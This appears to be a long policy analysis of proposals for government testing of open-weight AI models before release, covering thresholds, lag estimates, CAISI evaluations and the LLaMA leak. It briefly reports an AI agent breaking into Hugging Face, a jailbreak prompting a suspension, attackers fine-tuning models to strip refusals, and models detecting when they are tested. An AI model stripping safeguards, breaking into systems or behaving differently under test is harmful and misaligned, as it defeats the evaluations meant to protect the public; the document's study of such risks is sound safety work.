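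Amodei's second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open-weight models may pose more of this risk than closed ones, wherever they come from, because developers lose control of them after release. But he says banning American businesses from using such models would not help, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

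He proposes three measures instead:

- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling. Amodei argues that China makes too few chips of its own to overtake American developers without them.
- It should deter distillation on an industrial scale, which takes much less computing power than training from scratch and so lets Chinese companies partly evade the chip controls. He thinks it can bring them to within a few months of the American frontier but not past it.
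- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should undergo mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

The first measure would reduce Nvidia's sales, and the first two would hold back some of Anthropic's strongest competitors. The third would apply to Anthropic as well. This third measure goes well beyond the framework that officials finished a week later, which was voluntary, limited testing to cyber capabilities and exempted open models.

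Amodei says that testing, not a decision made in advance, should determine whether open models pose an extra risk. He mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training as one promising way to make open models safer. He admits that testing would have to be global to be effective, so the Chinese government would have to agree to it. He thinks agreement may be possible, at least on biological weapons, because China also has an interest in preventing them.

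The statement does not specify what should happen to a model that fails. Amodei presumably wants the government to be able to delay or stop its release. If so, he supports limiting open weights only for models with dangerous capabilities. That is very different from banning all open-weight models, although a developer whose model failed would still experience it as a ban.

His account of Anthropic's record is also disputed. Axios had described Anthropic and OpenAI as among the American laboratories lobbying Washington to shut out Chinese models. Amodei's denial concerns bans on open weights as a category, so it is compatible with lobbying for action against distillation, which could restrict many of the same Chinese models on different grounds.

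### OpenAI's change of company

OpenAI's position is less clear. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described OpenAI as siding with Anthropic against researchers, start-ups and others who want broad access to AI, but within five days OpenAI had signed Nvidia's letter.

OpenAI may have changed its mind, or it may have wanted to avoid the isolation that Anthropic accepted. But its two positions also conflict less than they seem to. The letter opposes prohibition but contains no objection to government tests, so a company could sign it and still want the government to examine open models closely. OpenAI has its own open-weight model to protect from a ban, and it already gives CAISI access to its closed models by agreement. If the government tested open models too, OpenAI's open competitors would face scrutiny closer to what OpenAI already accepts.

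### Would open models make people safer?

The signatories compare open weights with open-source software, which outsiders can examine for flaws. Researchers who have the weights can indeed run experiments, including further training, that the owner of a closed model might forbid. But the comparison fails once they find a flaw. Programmers who find a security flaw in open-source software publish a fix, and users who want to be safe install it. A model's flaw may be that it helps people make weapons, and anyone who wants that help will keep the old version.

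Amodei disputes that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. Neither side offers much evidence. In any case, the government could test a model for 30 days before release, and outsiders could still inspect it for as long as they liked afterwards.

The signatories have a stronger case when they say that closed models fail too. Attackers can breach them, users can misuse them, and outsiders may not be able to detect the failure. There were two good examples in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face and the Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's models over a reported jailbreak. They also say that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

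This is a strong argument against treating closed models as safe by default, but a much weaker one against testing open models, because it shows only that closed models need testing too, and Amodei agrees with that. The developer of a closed model can also withdraw it if it fails, as Anthropic did.

#### The Hugging Face case

The campaign's best example was the July attack on Hugging Face. A closed laboratory's agent caused the damage, and when closed models refused to help, Hugging Face used the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 instead. Nvidia afterwards set up the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry security group, and did not invite OpenAI, according to SAN.

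One reply is that closed developers should give defenders better access. If OpenAI and Anthropic had approved Hugging Face in advance for security work, their models might have been just as useful. The June order's "trusted partners" would receive models early for a similar reason. But this depends on the developer approving the right organisations before an attack. A small company that had been overlooked would still lack access, whereas it could immediately use an open-weight model on its own machines.

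The case shows that defenders benefit from having some capable open model, but not that developers should publish each new one without a test. Hugging Face used a model that had been public for weeks. If the Chinese government had held GLM-5.2 back for 30 days, Hugging Face would still have had an open model to use in July, though it might have been an older one, perhaps with worse results.

Amodei's broader reply is that what holds for cybersecurity may not hold for biology. A defender with a good model can find and repair weaknesses in software quickly. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to accelerate Covid-19 vaccines. If he is right, giving attackers and defenders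 the same model would favour the attackers. The letter's security argument covers only cyberattacks.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya examined Anthropic's proposals and found the company's cybersecurity concerns credible, but thought that restricting access would not stop sophisticated actors from obtaining advanced capabilities. That is probably true of a government with its own laboratories, but the argument is weaker for small groups, which gain the most from a free download.

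### Would a review hand the market to others?

#### China

The letter warns that restrictions could "drive innovation overseas", which most readers in Washington would take to mean China. If American developers publish less, businesses that want open weights will take them from Moonshot AI or DeepSeek. Many already do, because the Chinese models are cheap and good. Lawmakers acknowledged that open systems are difficult to control, and some doubted that anyone could reverse the trend towards them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026).

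This argument is close to decisive against a ban on publishing American open models, since a ban would remove the American alternatives and leave the Chinese ones on the internet. It is weaker against a test that delays a few of the most capable models by a month. A company choosing a model to build on for several years is unlikely to pick a Chinese one because Nemotron arrived four weeks late. It might pick one if American releases became unpredictable, which is a reasonable worry because the framework sets no deadline for the government's reply.

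Huang's remarks complicate the argument. If Chinese models are excellent and American companies should use them freely, then losing customers to them is mainly a commercial loss. Anyone who thinks the loss also endangers national security has to explain why American companies can safely run the models. Someone could hold both views, for instance because they worry more about long-term dependence on Chinese suppliers than about any particular model, but the July letter does not make that case.

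Amodei's position has a matching weakness, because he wants testing to be global but an American law would not apply to a laboratory in Beijing. Until China agrees to testing, American open models would have to meet a standard that their main competitors could ignore. The safety benefit would also shrink whenever a Chinese developer released an equally capable model untested.

#### Large incumbents

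David Sacks, the Trump adviser, has warned that scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, in which rules intended to improve safety protect the largest companies by making it harder for others to release models. Axios noted that closed laboratories stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open weights, and Mishcon de Reya also thought restrictions might favour large AI companies.

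Replies usually propose a capability threshold. Amodei, for example, points to recent industry proposals that would test only the most capable models and exempt less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. These proposals would exempt nearly all the signatories, most of whom do not train frontier models.

However, a threshold based on capability does not exempt a company just for being a start-up. Moonshot AI is a start-up, and it built a model that alarmed Washington. An American company that built an equally capable model, perhaps Reflection AI, would lose its exemption just as it became a serious competitor to OpenAI and Anthropic. It would then be dealing with government testers for the first time, while its larger rivals have done so since 2024.

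How much this matters depends on the design of the review. A published threshold, a fixed deadline and government-funded testers would keep the burden on newcomers fairly small. The White House framework is secret, so it gives newcomers no such assurance. The capture argument is much stronger against that process than against pre-release testing in general.

The argument is not wrong just because large companies make it. Nvidia, with a market value above $5 trillion, is an unlikely representative of small developers, but small developers also signed the letter.

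#### The cost of waiting

Delay would probably hurt small developers most, although the letter does not mention this. A start-up may have only one important model, investors who expect a launch, and nothing else to sell in the meantime. Google can keep selling its existing models while a new one is under review, and Nvidia can keep selling chips.

Open models also lose their value quickly. The UK AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months. A 30-day wait would lengthen it by between a seventh and a quarter, and a rival might release a better model in the meantime. None of the companies in the dispute has published an estimate of the loss from such a delay, so the loss is hard to weigh against the risk that a test might uncover.

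Testers could reduce the wait by starting before the developer finishes the model. The June order already lets developers ask about a model still under development. The letter's signatories also ask for public investment in evaluation frameworks. This would help make compulsory testing easier to bear, because a small company could run the standard tests itself before the government did.

### Opposing a ban and accepting a test

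SiliconANGLE's headline put Anthropic and Nvidia on the same side, and both companies oppose blanket bans. They differ over what should replace a ban. Anthropic wants the government to test every sufficiently capable model, while the July letter takes no position on government testing.

Several of the letter's 270 signatories accept some testing, so a signature does not necessarily mean opposition to pre-release review. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. Nvidia, Google, Meta and OpenAI all signed the September accord two months after the letter, promising to let outside auditors assess their controls. These arrangements are voluntary, and the CAISI agreements have mainly concerned closed models, so the companies might still oppose compulsory testing of open weights.

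Willison reads the letter more broadly, as an attempt to head off any government instinct to "ban or limit" open models in the name of safety. He considers this reasonable after the Commerce Department suspended Claude Fable 5. Having seen that suspension, a developer with no objection to the tests themselves might still resist a testing law, because it might doubt that officials with access to its unreleased model would stop at testing it.

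The disagreement is largely about what happens after a model does badly on a test. If the government can only report its findings, most signatories would lose little by accepting a test, but the public would gain little protection. If the government can block publication, the test would offer real protection, but it would also ban the release of models that fail. The letter and Amodei both avoid this question, but a law would have to settle it.

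Treating open and closed models alike has some support outside the companies. Mishcon de Reya argues that regulation should focus on capability, risk and enforceable controls rather than on openness alone. It also stresses that open models have legitimate professional uses, including the analysis of sensitive data and authorised security testing. On this view, open weights alone do not justify forbidding a model or exempting it from regulation. NTIA's support for testing in 2024 is consistent with this view.

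### Huang's testimony in December

By December Huang was speaking more cautiously. He had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive and returned to the post in November, so the industry's most prominent defender of open models was again in charge of Nvidia's policy. On 1 December he appeared before the leaders of two House committees in a closed session about chips reaching China.

Huang's written statement in *‘I take full responsibility’* repeats the main themes of the July letter. He writes that open models help researchers examine and improve AI, let start-ups build new businesses and keep the freedom to build from being limited to "a handful of companies". He also says Americans should have a choice of open and closed models, but only "with rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards" and within the limits set by the law and national security.

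The December statement goes further than the letter, in which openness made evaluation possible. In the statement, evaluation accompanies the use of any model, open or closed. Huang also acknowledged that policies on China and open models involve "real risks and difficult trade-offs", and said Nvidia's duty was to comply with whatever the government decided.

Huang's sentence does not endorse government review, however. He did not say who should evaluate the models, whether they should do so before publication, or what should happen after a bad result. The sentence concerns what Americans may use, not what a developer must do before publishing. Nvidia could satisfy it by testing Nemotron itself and posting the results with the weights.

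Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps* reads a lot into one phrase when it takes Huang to mean that American companies should release capable open models under legislation that does not yet exist. The article makes a better point about Hugging Face, which it describes as Nvidia's property. Anyone who rents enough computing power can download versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro from there with the safeguards removed. If Huang wants rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards for open models, Nvidia could start with Hugging Face without waiting for Congress.

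Two days later, Huang (2026) omitted the phrase from his statement to the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang*. He said only that open models are important to America's freedom to innovate and can help researchers improve AI, including its safety and security. The omission may mean nothing, because he had shortened the whole passage on policy, but it makes the earlier wording look less like a new commitment by Nvidia.

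Senators were concerned with other matters, chiefly the smuggling of Nvidia's chips. The company had announced stricter compliance measures on 30 November, but they did not satisfy its critics. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said that week's testimony had dealt "a serious blow to the company's credibility", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). That will make it harder for Nvidia to persuade Congress that it can evaluate its own open models without government testers.

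## When Nvidia's models would qualify and what a review would test

Nvidia expects to publish Nemotron 4 Super in early 2027. If the White House has extended its framework to open models by then, officials will have to decide whether it is capable enough to need a review. Their decision will depend on the trigger, the test for whether a developer must submit a model.

### Choosing a trigger

Officials could measure the computing power a developer used for training. Or they could test what the finished model can do and compare the results with a level set in advance or with the best closed model at the time.

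Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. EU law uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Compute is convenient for regulators because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it is a poor guide to a model's ability. The table below lists five models from data published by the research institute Epoch AI, whose Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score.

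| Model | Release | Weights | Training compute (operations) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Open | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 used about a quarter of GPT-4's training compute and scored 22 points higher. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations would have covered GPT-4 but not Kimi K2.5. Grok 4 used about 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and scored slightly lower. Epoch calls its compute figure for Grok 4 speculative, but only a very large error would erase a gap that size.

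The compute count also leaves out ability gained from other models. A developer that fine-tunes someone else's model, or distils a stronger one, gets a better model than you would expect from the amount of computing it did itself.

A trigger based on ability avoids these problems, but officials then have to choose between a fixed threshold and one that rises as closed models improve. Suppose the best open model always trails the best closed model by some months. If officials fix the threshold at the level of today's best closed model, open models will reach it after that delay, and every better open model will qualify too. If the threshold rises with the best closed models, an open model that stays the same distance behind may never reach it, however capable it becomes.

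Whether a leading open model would qualify for review depends on how far below the best closed model officials set the threshold, which would move as closed models improve. Epoch found that from January 2026 the leading open models trailed by an average of 8 ECI points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A model that trails by 8 points would not qualify if the threshold were 5 points below the best closed model, but would qualify on the day of release if it were 10 points below.

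Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, for example, published in April 2026, scored 151.6, so it would have qualified for review under a threshold fixed at GPT-5's score of 150. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 157.7, and under a threshold set 5 points below that, Kimi K2.6 would not have qualified, even though it would have been just as useful to an attacker.

The June order's classified cyber score is a fixed level unless the NSA changes it. The "frontier level" that WIRED reported could be a fixed level or a moving one.

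A threshold that rises as the strongest models improve makes sense for a government that mainly wants early notice of new abilities, because closed models usually have them first. A fixed threshold is better for open weights, because the danger depends on what people can do with the copies, and that doesn't shrink when OpenAI releases a stronger model. But ordinary models will eventually cross a fixed threshold too, so officials would need to raise it from time to time to avoid reviewing start-ups' models that add nothing to what anyone can already download.

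There is also a case for a lower threshold for open models than for closed ones. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, guidelines that the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.2. They reason that a closed developer's monitoring and access controls reduce the risk somewhat, whereas an open release reaches every kind of user at once. A skilled team can remove an open model's safeguards and republish it for people who could not have removed them themselves.

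The plan WIRED reported would include open models only at the same threshold as closed ones. Tse and colleagues' reasoning implies that this is too late, though they allow that the threshold could rise if open models help defenders enough to make society more resilient.

Scores are also too imprecise for a hard cut-off. GLM-5.1 scored 149.94, just below GPT-5's 150, but Epoch's uncertainty range for GLM-5.1 ran from about 148 to 157. Exempting it for falling 0.06 points short would be arbitrary. Testers would need to set a margin below the cut-off and look more closely at models that fall within it.

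### How far behind open models are

The usual measure of the lag between open and closed models is the number of months since a closed model first reached the open model's score. The result varies with the benchmarks and models compared.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the institute's estimates, including one for cyber abilities alone. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) covers only cyber. American government figures come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a page on a personal website, uses version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of benchmarks.

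| Source | Open model tested | Abilities | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Leading models | General | About 3 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading models since January | General | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
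| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

UK AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. UK AISI regards the longer tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

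Some of these lags may be underestimates. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compared public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not. CAISI's private testing of GLM-5.2 also suggests a larger gap. Z.ai placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but it scored 41.7 per cent on CAISI's test of rewriting software in another programming language, compared with 60.7 per cent for Opus 4.8. CAISI judged it significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6 on that kind of work.

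A lag of a few months can also correspond to a large gap in ability. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, which GPT-5.4 had done 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4-month lag matters if the threshold for review is fixed, but if the threshold moves with the best models, the 9-point gap matters instead.

NVIDIA (2025) announced the Nemotron 3 family in December 2025, in sizes called Nano, Super and Ultra. Six months later, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. That judgment puts the Nemotron models then available below GLM-5.2 and further than it from the closed frontier. The newer Nemotron 3.5 Decision is unlikely to concern a reviewer because it is a small model, with 8 billion parameters, that chooses from a set of options, for example when sorting documents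 or deciding which larger model should handle a request.

### Would Nemotron 4 Super qualify?

GPT-5.6 Sol is a useful fixed threshold because WIRED's report named GPT-5.6 as an example of the frontier level. OpenAI released it publicly on 9 July 2026. If the best open model follows 4 to 7 months later, it will reach that level between 9 November 2026 and 9 February 2027. With the 8-month lag that CAISI gave for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the date would be 9 March 2027. Nemotron 4 Super is due at about that time or soon after, so if it matches the best open models, it could well reach the threshold. If the threshold instead rose with each new OpenAI and Anthropic release, Nemotron 4 Super would probably fall short.

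This calculation assumes that open models will catch up with the latest closed models as quickly as they caught up with earlier ones. UK AISI warns against assuming that, because Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had ever measured. Its estimate of 4 to 7 months is how long open models took to reach the level before those jumps.

Kimi K3, the next strong open model, did not close the gap. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models had to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The most serious result was running code of the attacker's choice, which the most capable models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws and Kimi K3 on none. In "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached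 step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

These lags are not forecasts for Nvidia. Except for Epoch's averages, they all come from individual Chinese models that the testers chose because they were among the best open models of their time, and Nvidia has not yet published a model of that rank. Super was also the middle size in the previous family, and Tom's Hardware presumes that the later Nemotron 4 Ultra will be larger. Nvidia promises "frontier accuracy" for Super, but its most specific claim is up to five times the throughput, and a faster model is not necessarily more dangerous.

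Nemotron could also turn out stronger than the Chinese models' record suggests. Nvidia can easily get chips, whereas export controls restrict the Chinese developers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness in hacking. If that is right, a model trained with less distillation might have a different mix of strengths. Two security companies, ReversingLabs and Veracode, have also joined Nvidia's coalition to improve its models' performance on cybersecurity tasks. Because the framework tests only cyber capabilities, a model with an unremarkable general score could still qualify.

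### Testing what an attacker could make of the model

As OpenAI prepared to release gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tested versions of the model that they had deliberately made more harmful. Developers of earlier open models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, had reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. The OpenAI researchers, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that such results describe only the model as released, while a determined attacker would modify it.

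OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and millions of dollars for computing, who could train gpt-oss much further but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained one version to stop refusing requests and used OpenAI's best methods to make others as capable as possible in biology or hacking. They kept all these versions private.

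The researchers compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, open models that anyone could already download, to see how much gpt-oss would add. They also used OpenAI's closed model o3 as an upper reference point. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its internal safety rules at which a model could, for example, give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

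#### Biology

Further training made a substantial difference in biology. The released gpt-oss scored zero on a set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer, while the version with further training beat the human expert score of about 20 per cent. That version still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that task.

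Overall it was no more dangerous than o3. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. It scored about the same as o3 on tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but usually by a small margin.

#### Hacking

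The extra training did little to improve the model's hacking. Its score on professional-level competition puzzles rose slightly, within the range of chance, and remained below o3's. In simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. Other methods of raising the model's scores added at most four percentage points.

The model usually failed because it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools or gave up too early on promising approaches, rather than because it lacked security knowledge. OpenAI had already trained it extensively for this kind of general work, so the researchers were not surprised that further training on hacking puzzles made little difference.

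#### What the study can support

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase what open models can do in biology without substantially advancing the frontier. Their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

The comparison with other open models probably overstated the added risk, because the researchers made gpt-oss more dangerous but did not have the capacity to do the same to DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen3. The worst-case estimate may be too low, though, because a patient attacker might get further than the researchers did. They used fairly small sets of training data and simple tools, and they never tried putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training.

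OpenAI was also judging its own product. It published the results and brought in SecureBio, but it chose the tests and the ceiling, and it wanted to release the model. A government tester would not have that conflict of interest, but it would need to match OpenAI's skill at training, because a poor attempt to train a model to be dangerous makes the model look safer than it is.

The favourable result is weak evidence about a model published in 2027. Open models have since passed o3, the ceiling OpenAI used, at least in general ability. Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6 on Epoch's index, compared with 147.3 for o3. Wallace and colleagues thought it possible that even small open models would reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace. They also warned against judging each release only by what it adds, because a series of open models, each slightly better than the last, could reach a dangerous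 level without any single one seeming to matter. This risk is a strong reason to keep a fixed limit alongside any comparison with models already available.

### Safeguards that survive modification

Worst-case testing would matter less if developers could build safeguards that attackers could not remove. Most existing safeguards are easy to remove, and Tse and colleagues report that even fine-tuning a model for an ordinary business purpose can weaken them. Researchers' methods for checking whether a safeguard will last are also unreliable and can make it seem more durable than it is.

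Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is still the most promising approach. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues argued that filtering makes open-weight models more resistant to tampering. In a summary of this research, Tse and colleagues say that models trained on filtered data resist malicious fine-tuning far better than models whose developers tried to remove dangerous knowledge after training, and do no worse on unrelated tasks.

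OpenAI got less encouraging results with gpt-oss. The company had cut several sets of biology-related training data roughly in half, but when the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model without the same cuts, they found no clear effect on biological ability. The results don't necessarily conflict, because a model can still learn a subject from half as many documents, so the cuts may have been too small.

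Even a model whose training data has been thoroughly filtered can use dangerous information that someone gives it or that it finds with a search tool. Researchers also don't yet know which training material leads to which abilities. This makes filtering especially difficult for hacking, which relies heavily on ordinary programming knowledge that Nvidia's customers want the model to have. Filtering may therefore help most with biology, which the White House framework does not test.

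A developer has to filter data before training on it, so a tester who receives a nearly finished model 30 days before release cannot ask for better filtering without asking the developer to train much of the model again. If officials wanted to encourage filtering, they would have to speak to Nvidia long before then.

### What CAISI has tested so far

CAISI's work on Chinese models shows what an American review of open weights can already do. For GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's service. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that it had set the model up correctly. It then tested the model's general ability, hacking ability, resistance to attackers who try to take over an AI agent, and safeguards.

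GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, even when testers used publicly known tricks to get round its safeguards. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software without an obviously malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. It was much weaker at hacking than the leading closed models, scoring 21.4 per cent on the browser test against 57.2 per cent for Mythos Preview.

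CAISI switched off closed models' outer safeguards, such as filters, to measure the models' full ability. But it left every model's refusal training in place and did not test any version of GLM-5.2 with that training removed. CAISI calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss a year earlier had gone further than the published evaluation of GLM-5.2.

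The assessment of Kimi K3 was unusual because it came before the weights were public. Moonshot AI launched the model as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI released their first results on 23 July. They could run only some tests because of how Moonshot AI hosted the model, and they had no evident power to delay the release of the weights. Still, the assessment shows that a developer can create time for testing by launching an open model as a hosted service first.

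### Nvidia's own test suite

Nvidia has introduced its own testing suite, Model Risk Bench, together with Nemotron 4. Microsoft, Hugging Face, Reflection AI, Cisco, Scale AI and others contributed to the suite. Companies can use it to check a model before adopting it. It covers areas such as cybersecurity, data protection, harmful content, bias and how a model interacts with people. A company that finds a problem can train the model further and test it again.

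Common tests would also be useful to a government reviewer, and small developers could run them before submitting anything. But Model Risk Bench mainly tests whether a model will behave well in a customer's business. It checks for faults such as sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering its users, according to Tom's Hardware. A reviewer concerned with national security has to determine what a hostile expert could make the model do. The areas Nvidia named do not include biological weapons or tests of deliberately worsened versions of a model.

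The gpt-oss study is a better precedent for Nvidia to follow if it wants to persuade Congress that it can evaluate its own models. Nvidia has the computing power and training expertise to run a similar study on Nemotron 4 Super and publish the results with the weights.

### A review from submission to decision

If the White House extended the framework and Nvidia agreed to take part, Nvidia would first ask whether Nemotron 4 Super is a covered model. Asking early would help, because the June order sets no deadline for the reply.

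If a model qualifies for review, Nvidia has to give the testers access to it. They could measure ordinary performance on a hosted version, but they need the weights for worst-case testing because it involves training the model further. They also need somewhere to run the model. CDO Magazine's *NIST Seeks Industry Partners to Host Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) reported that in March 2026 NIST, CAISI's parent agency, looked for private contractors that could host open-weight models for its evaluations. MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* quotes the agency as saying that CAISI "requires" such services for its work.

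The testers would set the model up, check that it performs as Nvidia says and run the cyber benchmarks. In a thorough review, they would then repeat the benchmarks on a version that no longer refuses harmful requests and on one with extra training in hacking. They would compare the results with those of the best open models already available and of a closed model whose risks officials understand.

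#### Thirty days

The 30-day limit would probably be tight. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after the model's release, and NIST (2026) published it 31 days after. The evaluation did not include further training of the model. A tester who began with the simplest benchmarks might have a week left for worst-case testing, which matters most for open weights.

Nvidia could help by submitting an earlier version of the model, so that testers could prepare their methods before the review period started. But the model might change afterwards, and a result for a version from December might not hold for the one that Nvidia publishes in February. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers retest the affected parts after any material change to the training data, the later training or the tools a model can use.

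#### Possible outcomes

Tse and colleagues describe three possible decisions: full release of the weights, a restricted or gradual release, and suspension. Z.ai chose the second for GLM-5.3, citing the risk of misuse. Selected security partners tested the model first. The company then offered it to more users as a hosted service and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Nvidia could do the same, starting with security partners such as CrowdStrike. Under a voluntary framework, officials could suggest this but not require it.

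A gradual release is most useful when the danger is hacking, because the partners can use the model to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers have the model. That advantage ends once the weights are public, so the length of the delay should depend on how much repair work remains. A fixed 30 days could be too long or too short, depending on the model.

If the model did so badly in a review that officials wanted Nvidia to suspend it, Nvidia would have few quick remedies. Training the model to refuse more requests would not stop someone who can remove that training. The company could retrain the model on filtered data, publish a weaker one, or offer this one only as a hosted service, which would make it a closed model. All three options would be expensive.

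#### Who pays

The government paid for the servers when it tested GLM-5.2, and OpenAI paid for its own study of gpt-oss. The public does not know who would pay under the framework. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars. Imitating that attacker once would cost CAISI at least a tenth of its $10 million annual budget.

Charging developers would solve that problem, but the cost, though negligible for Nvidia, would matter to a start-up. If the purpose is to protect the public from a few very capable models, there is a good argument for publicly funding the tests.

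#### What a good result could miss

Even a careful review can measure only what people could do with the model at the time. People will keep the weights for years, while methods for training and directing models improve. For example, someone may build better software for splitting a long attack into manageable steps, a task gpt-oss was weak at. Tse and colleagues also note that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in tests less informative.

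As prices fall, attackers can afford more attempts, so a reviewer who allows a model only ten could easily underestimate what a patient attacker would achieve with a cheap model. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the worsened gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional hacking puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. They thought a well-resourced attacker might manage this when searching open-source code for flaws, though so many attempts would be hard to hide on a live system. UK AISI found that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. At those prices, 367 such runs would cost about $31,000 with Claude and $440 with DeepSeek.

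In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. By Epoch's measure, GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models at hacking. In July, Kimi K3, then the best open model at such work, had failed to take control through any of 41 known flaws in Chrome's engine. The two results are not directly comparable because the models and browsers were different, but a reviewer who had relied on the July result would have had little warning of the October one.

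## Enforcement once the weights are public

If a reviewer misses a danger, or a developer publishes a model without a review, officials may want to recall the weights. Meta tried this in 2023, after the weights of its first LLaMA models leaked.

### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, to researchers who asked for access and accepted a noncommercial licence. A week later someone posted a link to the whole package on the message board 4chan, and users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, as *Runaway LLaMA* recounts.

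Meta responded with copyright notices. On 20 March it asked GitHub to cut off access to llama-dl, a repository that people used to download the models (*Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email*, 2023). Meta's agent had looked at some of the forks, which are other users' copies of the repository, and believed that most of them infringed too, so GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network. Meta also asked Hugging Face to take down a page that a user had built around the smallest model. Hugging Face employee osanseviero announced the request in *Legal issue(s)* and invited both sides to discuss it in public.

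Hosting sites have a strong reason to comply with copyright takedown notices. According to GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy*, a single copyright claim can carry damages of up to $150,000, but American law protects a site from liability for its users' uploads if it follows the notice-and-takedown rules.

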